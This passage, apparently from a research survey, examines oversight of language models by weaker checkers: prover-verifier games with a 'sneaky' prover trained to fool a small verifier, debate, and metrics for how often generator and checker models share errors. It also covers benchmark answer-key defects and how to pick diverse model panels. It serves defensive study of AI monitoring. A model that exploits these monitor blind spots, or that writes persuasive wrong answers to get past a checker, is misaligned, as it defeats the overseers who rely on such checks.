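A developer can also train the generator to write for a weak checker. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with primary-school maths problems. A small model first learned to predict which solutions were correct. A larger model then learned to write solutions that the small model would accept, earning a reward for correct ones in a "helpful" role and for wrong ones in a "sneaky" role. The small model trained on the new solutions, and the cycle repeated.

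Over several rounds, the helpful role became more accurate and the small model became harder to fool. People working under time pressure also got better at judging the helpful solutions, but worse at judging the sneaky ones. The large model's accuracy improved only about half as much as it did when the researchers rewarded it just for right answers. The method also needs training problems with known answers, so it remains uncertain how well it would work where nobody can supply them.

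In *debate*, two strong models argue for different answers and a weaker one judges. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see, but results were mixed on maths, coding and logic, where the judge lacked skill rather than information. Debate therefore seems better at giving a weak judge missing information than at making up for missing skill. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated that oversight by debate would succeed about 52% of the time when the overseen model was 400 points stronger on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess.

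### From better answers to better checking

One argument for mixed panels is that a small model that answers some questions better than a large one should also be better at spotting the large one's errors on them. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) provides some support for this. GPT-4 and GPT-5 tried to solve each problem and separately assessed the steps of a solution to it. The table gives the share of assessments that were correct.

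| Model and problems | Problems it had solved | Problems it had got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 48.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5, GSM8K | 50.2% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4, MATH | 61.5% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5, MATH | 70.5% | 24.6% |

Both models assessed solutions far better when they could solve the problem themselves. Some of the difference is probably because solutions to hard problems are also hard to assess. Solving a problem did not make the models reliable at assessing solutions to it, since they still got between 30% and 51% of those assessments wrong.

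The study compares each model with itself rather than a small model with a large one. No published study appears to measure how well a smaller model judges a larger one's answers to questions that the smaller model has been confirmed to answer better. The closest result is the 7B checker that caught more errors than GPT-4o on some reasoning questions, but no one has shown that it was better at answering them.

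When a program can compare two answers, as on the Jigsaw questions, the small model doesn't have to judge the larger model's answer. If the 4B model saw that answer first, it might accept it, as Qwen2.5-72B accepted GPT-4o's mistake about primes. If that happened on 15 of the 45 errors that its independent answers expose, the catch rate would fall from 75% to 50%. Proofs, reports and most code have no single answer to compare, so the small model has to judge the larger model's work.

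A small experiment could settle the matter. Both models would answer a fresh set of questions on which the smaller one is known to do better. The smaller model would then judge the larger one's answers, once seeing only the final answers and once seeing the full reasoning. As a baseline, the larger model would judge the same answers in a new session. The analysis should focus on questions that only the smaller model got right, because its advantage in answering is useful for checking only if it rejects the larger model's wrong answers to those questions.

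## Measuring how often models are wrong together

A checker that makes the same mistake as the generator will let that mistake through, however well it does on other questions. An overseer can measure the overlap in their mistakes in advance by giving both models questions with known answers and recording which ones each gets wrong. Several metrics can summarize this overlap, but some are misleading when one model is much weaker than the other.

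### Raw agreement and error consistency

The simplest measure is the share of questions on which two models agree, but good models agree mostly because both are right. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of yes/no questions and err independently. They agree on 82%, since both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. Two models that are each right half the time and err independently agree on 50%. The first pair agrees more often because its models are more accurate, and neither pair shares more errors than chance would produce.

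*Error consistency*, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced in *Beyond accuracy* to compare image-recognition networks with people, corrects for this. It starts with the observed overlap, c_obs, which is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. It then subtracts the overlap expected from independent models with the same accuracies, a₁ and a₂:

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

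κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 1 means the models are right and wrong on exactly the same questions, and 0 means they overlap as much as independent models would. A negative κ means they overlap less than that, which an overseer would want.

In the Jigsaw example, the 4B and 30B-A3B models were both right on 81 of the 150 questions and both wrong on 15, so c_obs is 0.64. Independent models with the same accuracies (84% and 60%) would give 0.568, so κ is (0.64 − 0.568)/(1 − 0.568), or about 0.17.

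According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025), κ for two equally accurate models is the share of questions on which the second model would have to copy the first one's result, right or wrong, while answering the rest independently, to produce the observed overlap.

κ is harder to interpret when accuracies differ. If the generator is right 95% of the time and the checker 60%, κ can't exceed 0.15, even if the checker fails every question the generator fails. A low κ between a large model and a small one may therefore reflect only the gap in accuracy. For comparisons with people, Klein and colleagues recommend test questions that the people get right half the time, because κ then equals the copied share whatever the other side's accuracy. The same mathematics applies to questions that the generator gets right half the time.

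κ is also noisy. To get a confidence interval, Klein and colleagues use *bootstrapping*, which means drawing new samples of questions from the original set many times and recalculating κ each time. Even with 400 questions, the intervals in their simulations were about 0.2 wide. For Jigsaw's 150 questions, the interval runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.31, so the two models may be close to independent or may share a good many errors. The estimate is worst when one model is nearly perfect, since a model with no errors in the sample always gives a κ of zero.

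### Different wrong answers and CAPA

Error consistency counts two wrong answers as a match even when they differ. With more than two options, this overstates the danger, because a program that compares the answers would notice the disagreement. Goel and colleagues correct for this with *chance adjusted probabilistic agreement* (CAPA). It uses the same formula as κ but redefines both quantities:

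c_obs = average over all questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (k − 1)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o, and the sum runs over the k options of a question. The sum equals the chance that the models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. In the second line, p̄₁ and p̄₂, the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, replace accuracy.

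The formula divides by k − 1 because two independent models that are both wrong would pick the same wrong option with probability 1/(k − 1), assuming all wrong options are equally likely to be picked. Goel and colleagues could not estimate how often a model picks each wrong option, because the letters A to D mean something different in every question.

Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 four-option questions right, with both right on 55 and both wrong on 15. Their error consistency is 0.29 regardless of which wrong answers they choose. CAPA, when calculated from final answers alone by giving each chosen option a probability of 1, is 0.06 if the models choose different wrong answers on all 15 questions, 0.25 if they choose the same wrong answer on nine, and 0.38 if they do so on all 15. On two-option questions, this version of CAPA equals error consistency.

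When CAPA is computed from probabilities, it can be low because the models are uncertain, even if they don't differ. A model split 51 to 49 between two options has an observed agreement of only 0.50 with an exact copy of itself. For a checker that has to give a verdict, the version based on final answers is easier to interpret.

CAPA also has a version for questions without options, such as most maths problems. Independent models would almost never give the same wrong answer to these questions, so c_exp is just a₁a₂. For more than two models, Goel and colleagues average c_obs and c_exp over all pairs.

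An overseer who compares answers may want two simpler numbers, which Tieman and Markou (2026) call joint failure (J) and error agreement (E) in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. J is the share of questions both models get wrong, among those that at least one gets wrong. E is the share of questions on which they give the same wrong answer, among those that both get wrong. In the four-option example with nine matches, at least one model is wrong on 45 questions, so J is 15/45 and E is 9/15. Their product is 0.2, so comparing answers would miss the error on 20% of those 45 questions and expose an error on the other 80%.

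*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses E alone, calculated from public leaderboards covering 349 and 71 models. E excludes agreement that comes from both models being right. But it doesn't show how often both are wrong, and on yes/no questions it is always 100%.

All the chance corrections above assume that independent models would spread their errors evenly over the questions, but real questions differ in difficulty. Suppose that two models always answer the same half of the questions correctly, and that each fails independently 50% of the time on the other half. Their error consistency is 0.33, although the only thing their errors share is that the same questions are hard for both models.

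Tieman and Markou remove part of this effect. They use the other 36 models in their study to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide, so that a wrong option every model tends to choose doesn't count as a similarity between two particular models. This correction makes sense for studying how alike two models are, but the uncorrected count matters more for oversight, because an overseer misses a shared error whether it comes from a hard question, a commonly chosen wrong option or similar training.

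### False agreement

Gorbett and colleagues work with that count directly. Two models judge the same set of false claims, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each wrongly accepts. *False agreement* (FA) is the share that both accept, so that neither raises an objection. Score each model 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and let ρ be the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of scores. Then

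FA = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. The equation follows from the definition of correlation, so it holds for any two models. False agreement also has fixed limits:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ FA ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

Two models can't share more errors than the more accurate one makes. If their error rates add up to more than 100%, some overlap is unavoidable.

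Suppose the first model, whose verdicts the overseer wants to check, wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and the second accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, false agreement would be 0.5%. At a ρ of 0.3, it would be about 2.5%, and the maximum is 5%. Replacing the second model with a weaker one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's, with an error rate of 15% and a ρ of 0.1, would give a false agreement of about 2.6%. The table gives the results for 1,000 false claims, 100 of which the first model wrongly accepts.

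| Second model | Both wrong | First model's errors exposed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% error rate, independent | 5 | 95 | 45 |
| 5% error rate, ρ = 0.3 | 25 | 75 | 25 |
| 5% error rate, greatest possible overlap | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 15% error rate, ρ = 0.1 | 26 | 74 | 124 |

The extra diversity doesn't help, because the weaker model exposes about as many errors as the original does at a ρ of 0.3 and raises five times as many false alarms. At a ρ of 0.1, the weaker model would need an error rate below about 14% to reduce the number of shared errors.

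The second model exposes a share 1 − FA/p₁ of the first model's errors, which is the catch rate when every disagreement counts as a flag. Gorbett and colleagues instead divide by the smaller of the two error rates, which gives the share for whichever model is more accurate. This can mislead someone choosing a checker. Switching to the weaker checker in the example raises their measure from 51% to 74%, even though slightly more errors get through.

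On Jigsaw, disagreement exposed 75% of the larger model's errors. If the two models had erred independently, it would have exposed 84%.

Like κ, ρ can be misleadingly low when one model is much weaker than the other. If the generator errs 5% of the time and the checker 40%, the largest possible ρ is 0.28, and at that value the checker errs every time the generator does. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report ρ as a share of its maximum. An overseer can avoid the problem by calculating false agreement directly.

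Across 15 open models and five datasets, the researchers found an average ρ of 0.25 between models' verdicts, after adjusting for a tendency to say yes too often. False agreement averaged 13.3%, and 9.3 percentage points of that would have occurred even if the models' errors were independent. The models' inaccuracy therefore mattered more than the correlation. The researchers also trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. Probes reduced false agreement to 9.1% only because they were more accurate; their errors were at least as correlated.

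These rates come from models judging fixed claims. Gorbett and colleagues did not test one model judging another's output, where they expect errors may be more correlated. A good generator also makes few errors, so estimates of how often a checker catches them are imprecise. If the generator gets 20 of 1,000 questions wrong and the checker catches 15 of those errors, the estimated catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 91%.

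### When every model is wrong

The *all-wrong rate* (β) of a group of models is the share of questions that every one of them gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win*, uses it to derive an upper limit on the group's accuracy. A *router* chooses one model for each question, a vote returns the most common answer, and a *cascade* starts with a cheap model and passes difficult questions to a stronger one. All three return an answer that some member gave, so they are wrong whenever every member is wrong, and their accuracy can't exceed 1 − β.

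A group can therefore improve on its best member by at most that member's error rate minus β. On Jigsaw, that is 16% minus 10%, or 6 percentage points.

An overseer who sends disagreements to a person isn't bound by this limit, because models that are all wrong often give different answers. An error gets through only when they all give the same wrong answer. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) measured how often this happened with four models from different developers. It happened on none of 60 problems from AIME (a maths competition), 0.4% of MATH-500 (also competition maths) and 3.0% of GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

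Liu treats the chance that all the models give the same wrong answer as the chance that they all err, multiplied by the chance that they then all make the same popular mistake. If each wrong answer has a 50% chance of being that mistake, four models that all err will all make it only one time in 16.

Pairwise measures can't determine β, because groups of models with identical pairwise results can have different all-wrong rates. Suppose models A, B and C answer four yes/no questions. The table lists which of them are wrong in two possible cases.

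| Question | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both cases, each model is wrong on half of the questions, and any two models are both wrong on exactly a quarter of all questions, as they would be if their errors were independent. Error consistency and ρ are therefore zero for every pair, but β is 0% in case 1 and 25% in case 2.

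A low β doesn't guarantee an accurate majority vote, either, because β shows how often at least one member has the right answer, but not whether a vote will select it. In case 1, a majority vote gets only one question right, because two models are wrong on each of the other three. In case 2, it gets three right, the most that β allows.

Chen also uses β to set a limit on accuracy that an overseer can calculate before building a system that combines models. The overseer counts the test questions that every model gets wrong and calculates a 95% confidence interval for β from that count. If the lower end is 3%, no router, vote or cascade is likely to exceed 97% accuracy on questions of the same kind. Subtracting a cautious estimate of the best single model's accuracy from that limit gives the largest gain the overseer can reasonably expect.

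### The 17 questions that no model could answer

Chen's own data show how easily this can go wrong. In June 2026, Chen reported results for 67 models from 21 providers on 330 questions from MATH-500. The grading program marked every model wrong on 17 questions, so β was 5.2%. This was higher than the pairwise correlations predicted, and the excess grew as more models joined the group, as would happen if all the models shared a blind spot.

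In September, Chen published an audit of those questions. Sixteen had grading defects, and the other had an answer that had been cut off. Some reference answers, such as "x=5" and "864 inches²", were in a form that no response could match. With the grading corrected, there was no question that all 67 models got wrong, and most of the other all-wrong counts also fell to zero.

| Questions | All models wrong, June | All models wrong, after the audit |
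|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 0 of 330 |
| MATH-Hard (the hardest problems of the same kind) | 13 of 298 | 0 |
| Competition programming | 5 of 63 | 0 |
| GPQA without its answer options | 10 of 79 | 0 of 54 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 1 of 124 | 1 of 124 |

Most of the ten GPQA questions had no clear answer without the answer options, so Chen screened the set and kept 54 questions. The number of questions that every model fails depends somewhat on the grading. A panel of five models graded the answers by majority vote. If an answer counts as right only when all five judges accept it, every model fails the same four of the 54 questions. Some of the programming problems have several correct outputs, and the number that every model failed fell to zero only with special checkers that accept all the correct outputs. Reviewers judged the one remaining MMLU-Pro question to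 be ambiguous.

The defects affected far more than 17 questions. The best model's score on MATH-500 was 83.6% in June and 98.8% after the audit, a difference of about 50 questions. The June count would also have produced a false certificate. With 17 failures in 330, the lower end of the interval for β is about 3%, so the certified ceiling for any combination of models would have been 97%, which is below the best single model's score after the audit. The interval doesn't prevent this error because it accounts for chance in the choice of questions, not for mistakes in the answer key.

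Chen published the corrections on the project's web page. No revised version of the paper seems to have appeared, so the June figures are still in circulation.

The audit doesn't affect the ceiling of 1 − β or the argument about pairwise measures, because both are mathematical. But it removes the evidence that current models share a blind spot on these tests. This is encouraging for mixed panels because at least one of the 67 models almost always has the right answer, although the overseer still has to work out which one. A panel of only three of these models will usually have a higher β than the whole group, and it can't have a lower one.

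Answer-key errors are common. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* lists ambiguous questions, incorrect keys and grading faults, such as a program that rejects "4.00" when the key says "4". OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, are broken. Some of its tests require details missing from the instructions, so they reject correct work from every model.

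Errors in the answer key make independent models look correlated. Suppose two models each answer 95% of questions correctly and err independently, but the key is wrong on 20 of 1,000 questions. The grader marks both models wrong on all 20, so their measured error correlation ρ is about 0.28 instead of zero. As models improve, the key accounts for a larger share of their apparent shared errors.

Labeling mistakes don't explain all of the measured correlation. One of the datasets that Gorbett and colleagues used consists of simple statements with almost no labeling mistakes, and the models' errors on it were still correlated (ρ = 0.28).

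An overseer should therefore read the questions that every model got wrong before drawing any conclusion from β or ρ. There are usually few of them; Liu's 3.0% on GPQA, for example, is about six questions. Liu's MMLU-Pro result needs particular care. The four models gave the same wrong answer to 14.3% of 1,000 questions, and their majority answer was right on only 46%, surprisingly low for models of this class.

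Reading a sample of the questions that every model got right can also reveal shared errors that the tests missed. Some of the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro, for example, have tests that check too little and accept incomplete work.

### Shared errors without an answer key

In real use there is no answer key, but contradictions can still reveal some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its complement, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, they pair the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 with the claim that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, even if nobody knows which. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. The fraction of pairs on which this happens is the *consistency floor*, and false agreement can't be lower than that.

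Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim. False agreement is then 10%, and the consistency floor, which the overseer can calculate without labels, is 6%.

In the other four cases, at least one of the models accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. If both do, their verdicts don't reveal the error, because two models that both accept "larger" and reject "smaller" are as consistent with themselves and each other as two models that are right. Collecting more verdicts of the same kind doesn't help, because swapping which claim is true would leave every verdict unchanged.

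The share of false agreement that the floor accounts for depends on how consistent the models are. With the models' ordinary verdicts, the share was 71–98%, depending on the dataset, but mainly because the models were so biased toward "yes" that they often accepted both claims. Adjusting for this bias lowered the share to 30–78%. On three of the four datasets, 8–37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but the floor could certify a false share of only 2–11%.

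A model that has learned to answer complementary claims consistently will have a floor near zero no matter how often it is wrong. Common misconceptions are also likely to go undetected, because a model that has learned one will tend to accept the false claim and reject the true one. A high floor therefore proves there is a problem, but a low floor is not evidence that two models err independently. The proof also requires well-formed pairs, because if both claims in a pair are true, two models that accept both have made no mistake.

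Confidence can help find some of the errors that two probes share. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both probes accepted by how close the less certain probe was to rejecting them. Among the least certain 10%, about 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the accepted claims. Reviewing this group would find more errors than reviewing a random sample of the same size, but it would miss most of the shared errors.

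## Why models share errors, and how to choose ones that differ

Engineers of safety-critical software dealt with shared errors long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and compares the outputs. A mistake by one team should show up as a disagreement. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), high costs mostly confined the idea to safety-critical work, but language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are trying it again.

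Some of these systems work much like a generator and a checker. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects and backup procedures take over. Swedish State Railways used a similar system around Gothenburg, which turned the signals red if its two programs disagreed. Neither system can detect an error if both programs make the same one.

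### Twenty-seven programs for one job

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

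Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But their failures coincided far more often than they would have if they were independent, and on some tests eight programs failed at once. Even if every program had failed independently on 1% of the tests, a higher rate than any of them had, eight or more would have failed together only about once in five billion tests.

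The experiment counted a program as failing if any of its 241 output values differed from the reference program's, so programs that failed together did not always give the same wrong output. Comparing their outputs would therefore have exposed some of these failures. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described the experiment inaccurately.

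The students hadn't worked together, so something else must have led them to fail on the same inputs. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

### How difficulty alone produces shared errors

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically why this happens. Imagine all the programs that people might write for a job, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. If we pick two of these programs at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

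P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent, and Var(θ) is the variance in difficulty across inputs. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. If some inputs are harder than others for everyone, two programs will fail together more often than (E[θ])², even if they were written separately.

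Littlewood and Miller extended this to programs written by different methods in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Each method has its own difficulty for each input, θ_A and θ_B, so

P(A and B both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is a covariance, which is negative when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

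Suppose the inputs are split into two halves. Programs written by method A fail on 2% of the first half and 18% of the second, and programs written by method B do the reverse, so every program fails on 10% of inputs overall.

| Pair | Both fail, first half | Both fail, second half | Both fail, overall | First program's failures that the second avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two A programs | 0.04% | 3.24% | 1.64% | 83.6% |
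| Two independent programs | 1% | 1% | 1% | 90% |
| An A and a B program | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 96.4% |

A true reversal between a large and a small model is like the pairing of A with B, because the small model does well on questions the large one finds hard. But the small model is usually worse overall. Suppose the large model gets 2% of ordinary yes/no questions and 18% of reversal questions wrong, while the small model gets 30% of the ordinary questions and 5% of the reversal questions wrong. If the overseer flags every disagreement and the models err independently within each kind of question, the large model will be wrong in about 81% of the flagged reversal questions, but in under 5% of the flagged ordinary ones. The overseer should therefore consult the small model only on reversal questions.

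Difficulty also varies within a reversal, so the two models will still share some errors there, as they did on the Jigsaw questions.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes Eckhardt and Lee's model as essentially conceptual because its parameters are difficult to estimate. This is less of a problem with language models, since hundreds of them have answered the same benchmark questions. A second limitation still applies. Both reliability models describe what to expect on average from a randomly chosen pair of programs, as Popov and Strigini (1998) point out in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, but an overseer has to know about one specific pair.

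Language models also have more in common than the students' programs did. They learn from much of the same text, and some are modified copies of others, so their errors may overlap more than difficulty alone would predict.

### How alike language models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al.) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they picked wrong options at random. On a leaderboard run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%. Part of the excess arises because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

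Some pairs of models made nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two were directly related. An overseer who paired them because they came from different companies would have caught almost none of their errors.

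Kim and colleagues estimated that, on the Hugging Face data, agreement on wrong answers was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. Many of these models are other people's fine-tuned or merged versions of a few base models, such as Qwen2.5, so models with the same architecture may often descend from the same base model.

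On HELM, coming from the same company raised two models' agreement by only 2.2 points, and accuracy had a larger effect. The table shows the agreement predicted by the paper's equation for two models from different companies. "Strong" and "weak" models have accuracy one standard deviation above and below the average.

| Pair | Same wrong answer, when both are wrong |
|---|---|
| Two weak models | 52% |
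| A weak and a strong model | 58% |
| Two strong models | 74% |

Errors also overlapped when 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. The researchers simulated a market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates whom the models correctly ranked low, so the 20% doesn't measure shared errors alone.

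Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy on two hard benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. They measured similarity with their metric CAPA, which captures agreement beyond what the models' accuracy predicts. The trend held within individual subjects and with other measures of similarity.

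These results may not apply fully to current models. Both studies date from 2025, and the models on the Hugging Face leaderboard answered MMLU-Pro questions without reasoning first. Reasoning might remove some of the shared mistakes.

### Which causes researchers have tested

Shared web data is an obvious explanation for shared errors, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. A direct test would train similar models on separate collections of text and compare their errors, which none of these studies did. Gorbett and colleagues ran a much smaller version of this test on the probes they used to read models' internal activity, training the two probes in each pair on separate halves of the examples. This lowered the error correlation by 0.04 for one type of probe and did not lower it for the other, and false agreement barely changed. However, the test varied only the probes' training data,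 not the far larger collections used to train the models.

*Distillation*, training one model on another's outputs, could pass errors directly from one model to the other. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers to keep distillation from affecting their results, but a developer can also train on a competitor's outputs, so some effect may remain. Tieman and Markou suspect that similar data, architectures and training methods, and potentially distillation, explain why the 38 models they studied were so alike. They call this an intuition and did not test it.

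*Similar post-training* has somewhat better support. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with capability among models trained to follow instructions than among base models. They suggest this may be because developers use similar instruction data.

Confidence might explain part of this difference. CAPA uses the probabilities models give to each answer, and later training often makes those probabilities more extreme. Two models that already favour the same wrong answer will then get a higher CAPA even if neither changes its answer.

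*Architecture* may matter too. Most language models are transformers, which look back over all the earlier text as they process each token. Mamba models instead keep a running summary of that text. Goel and colleagues compared two Falcon models, one Mamba and one transformer, with two transformers of similar size and accuracy from other developers. They used CAPA, which is higher when models make more similar mistakes.

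| Pair | CAPA, base models | CAPA, instruction-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

The researchers conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. The base models fit this view, since the two Falcon models were the most alike despite their different architectures. But the Falcon Mamba model was much less similar to Llama and Mistral than the Falcon transformer was, especially after instruction training. The comparison included only one Mamba family, so it is hard to tell how much of this difference comes from the architecture.

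*Hard questions* cause shared errors in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. Goel and colleagues tested whether they also explain why stronger models are more alike, by sorting questions according to how many models got them right. Similarity was roughly the same at every level of difficulty and rose only slightly on the hardest questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend. The test doesn't measure how much of the overlap between two models comes from differences in difficulty between questions. Gorbett and colleagues think errors probably concentrate on claims that are hard for every model, such as popular misconceptions, but they didn't test this.

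*Ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys* could create a false trend between capability and shared errors, because they account for a larger share of the apparent shared errors when models are accurate. Suppose models err independently on four-option questions and the key is wrong on 2% of them.

| True accuracy of both models | Same "wrong" answer, when the key marks both wrong |
|---|---|
| 60% | 35% |
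| 80% | 46% |
| 95% | 87% |

The models in this example have no real tendency to make the same mistakes, yet their measured agreement rises steeply with accuracy. Neither the estimates by Kim and colleagues nor the three tests of possible causes by Goel and colleagues account for wrong answer keys. Grading defects have produced one apparent blind spot shared by 67 models, so they may explain part of this trend too.

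### Pairing models from different families

An overseer who can't tell why models share errors might choose models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this approach with 15 open models from five families. They used *mass-mean* probes, which compare a model's activity on a claim with its average activity on true and on false claims, and *logistic* probes, which fit a standard statistical classifier to the same activity.

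| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing across families lowered the correlation with both probes, but it reduced false agreement only slightly with one and not at all with the other. Two of the families contained only one model each, so those models appeared only in cross-family pairs. Both were less accurate than average, which made cross-family pairs look worse.

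Leaving them out barely changed the result. False agreement still fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with mass-mean probes, and it stayed at 8.4% with logistic probes. With mass-mean probes, the part of false agreement due to correlation fell from 4.9 to 3.8 percentage points. The part due to the models' separate error rates, which changing families does not reduce, stayed at about 5 points.

When the researchers compared only models of similar size, neither the lower correlation nor the lower false agreement was statistically significant. But only 72 comparisons remained, so the researchers could have missed a modest benefit.

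False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. A cross-family pair can so be much better or much worse than a same-family pair, and knowing who developed the models does little to predict which.

### Choosing models by how they write

Tieman and Markou looked for a better guide in the models' ordinary writing. Their method needs no labelled answers from the task the models will perform. They collected repeated responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then used a file compressor, a program that shortens text by exploiting patterns in it, to measure how much pairs of responses had in common. Two responses that share patterns take up less space when compressed together than separately.

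The *normalised compression distance* between responses x and y is

NCD = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

where C is the compressed size and xy is one response followed by the other. Suppose the responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 bytes together. The distance is (700 − 400)/500, or 0.6. If they had nothing in common, they would take up about 900 bytes together and the distance would be 1.

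This distance also depends on how long the responses are and which characters they contain. To remove that effect, the researchers randomly shuffled the bytes in each response, which keeps the length and characters but destroys the order, and calculated the distances again. They then subtracted the part of the original distance that they could predict from the shuffled responses. The remainder reflects how the responses are put together.

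Model pairs that differed more on the compression measure tended to share fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after controlling for capability and differences in meaning. The average correlation was only −0.22, so the measure explains about 5% of the variation in how pairs rank. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors after controlling for the compression measure.

The researchers also used the measure to choose groups of five models. They scored all 501,942 possible groups by how many effectively distinct models each contained, from 1 if all five were alike to 5 if all were completely different. They compared the 200 most diverse groups with other groups of similar capability. An answer won if at least three of the five models gave it.

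| Per 100 questions | Diverse groups | Groups of similar capability |
|---|---|---|
| Correct majority answer | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong majority answer | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No majority | 16.2 | 15.7 |

Choosing diverse groups therefore removed about one in ten wrong majority answers. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 0.4 to 2.2 wrong answers per 100 questions.

The evidence that diversity helps is weaker when the overseer sends every disagreement to a person. An error then gets through only if all five models give the same wrong answer. When all five were wrong, the models in diverse groups gave the same answer less often, but the difference could have been due to chance. Diverse groups did have about 0.4 fewer questions per 100 that all five models got wrong, and that difference was statistically significant.

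The method is still useful for narrowing down a list of candidates when labelled questions are scarce. The choice of compressor matters, since the link with shared errors was weaker with two common ones, gzip and bzip2. The overseer also needs to know how capable the models are, because a model can be unusual just because it performs badly.

### Mixing sizes instead of developers

There is less evidence on mixing sizes. Kim and colleagues found that models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed less on wrong answers when their sizes differed more. Agreement was 2.2 points lower for each standard deviation increase in the size gap, after allowing for company, architecture and accuracy. This effect is small, less than a third as large as that of a shared architecture.

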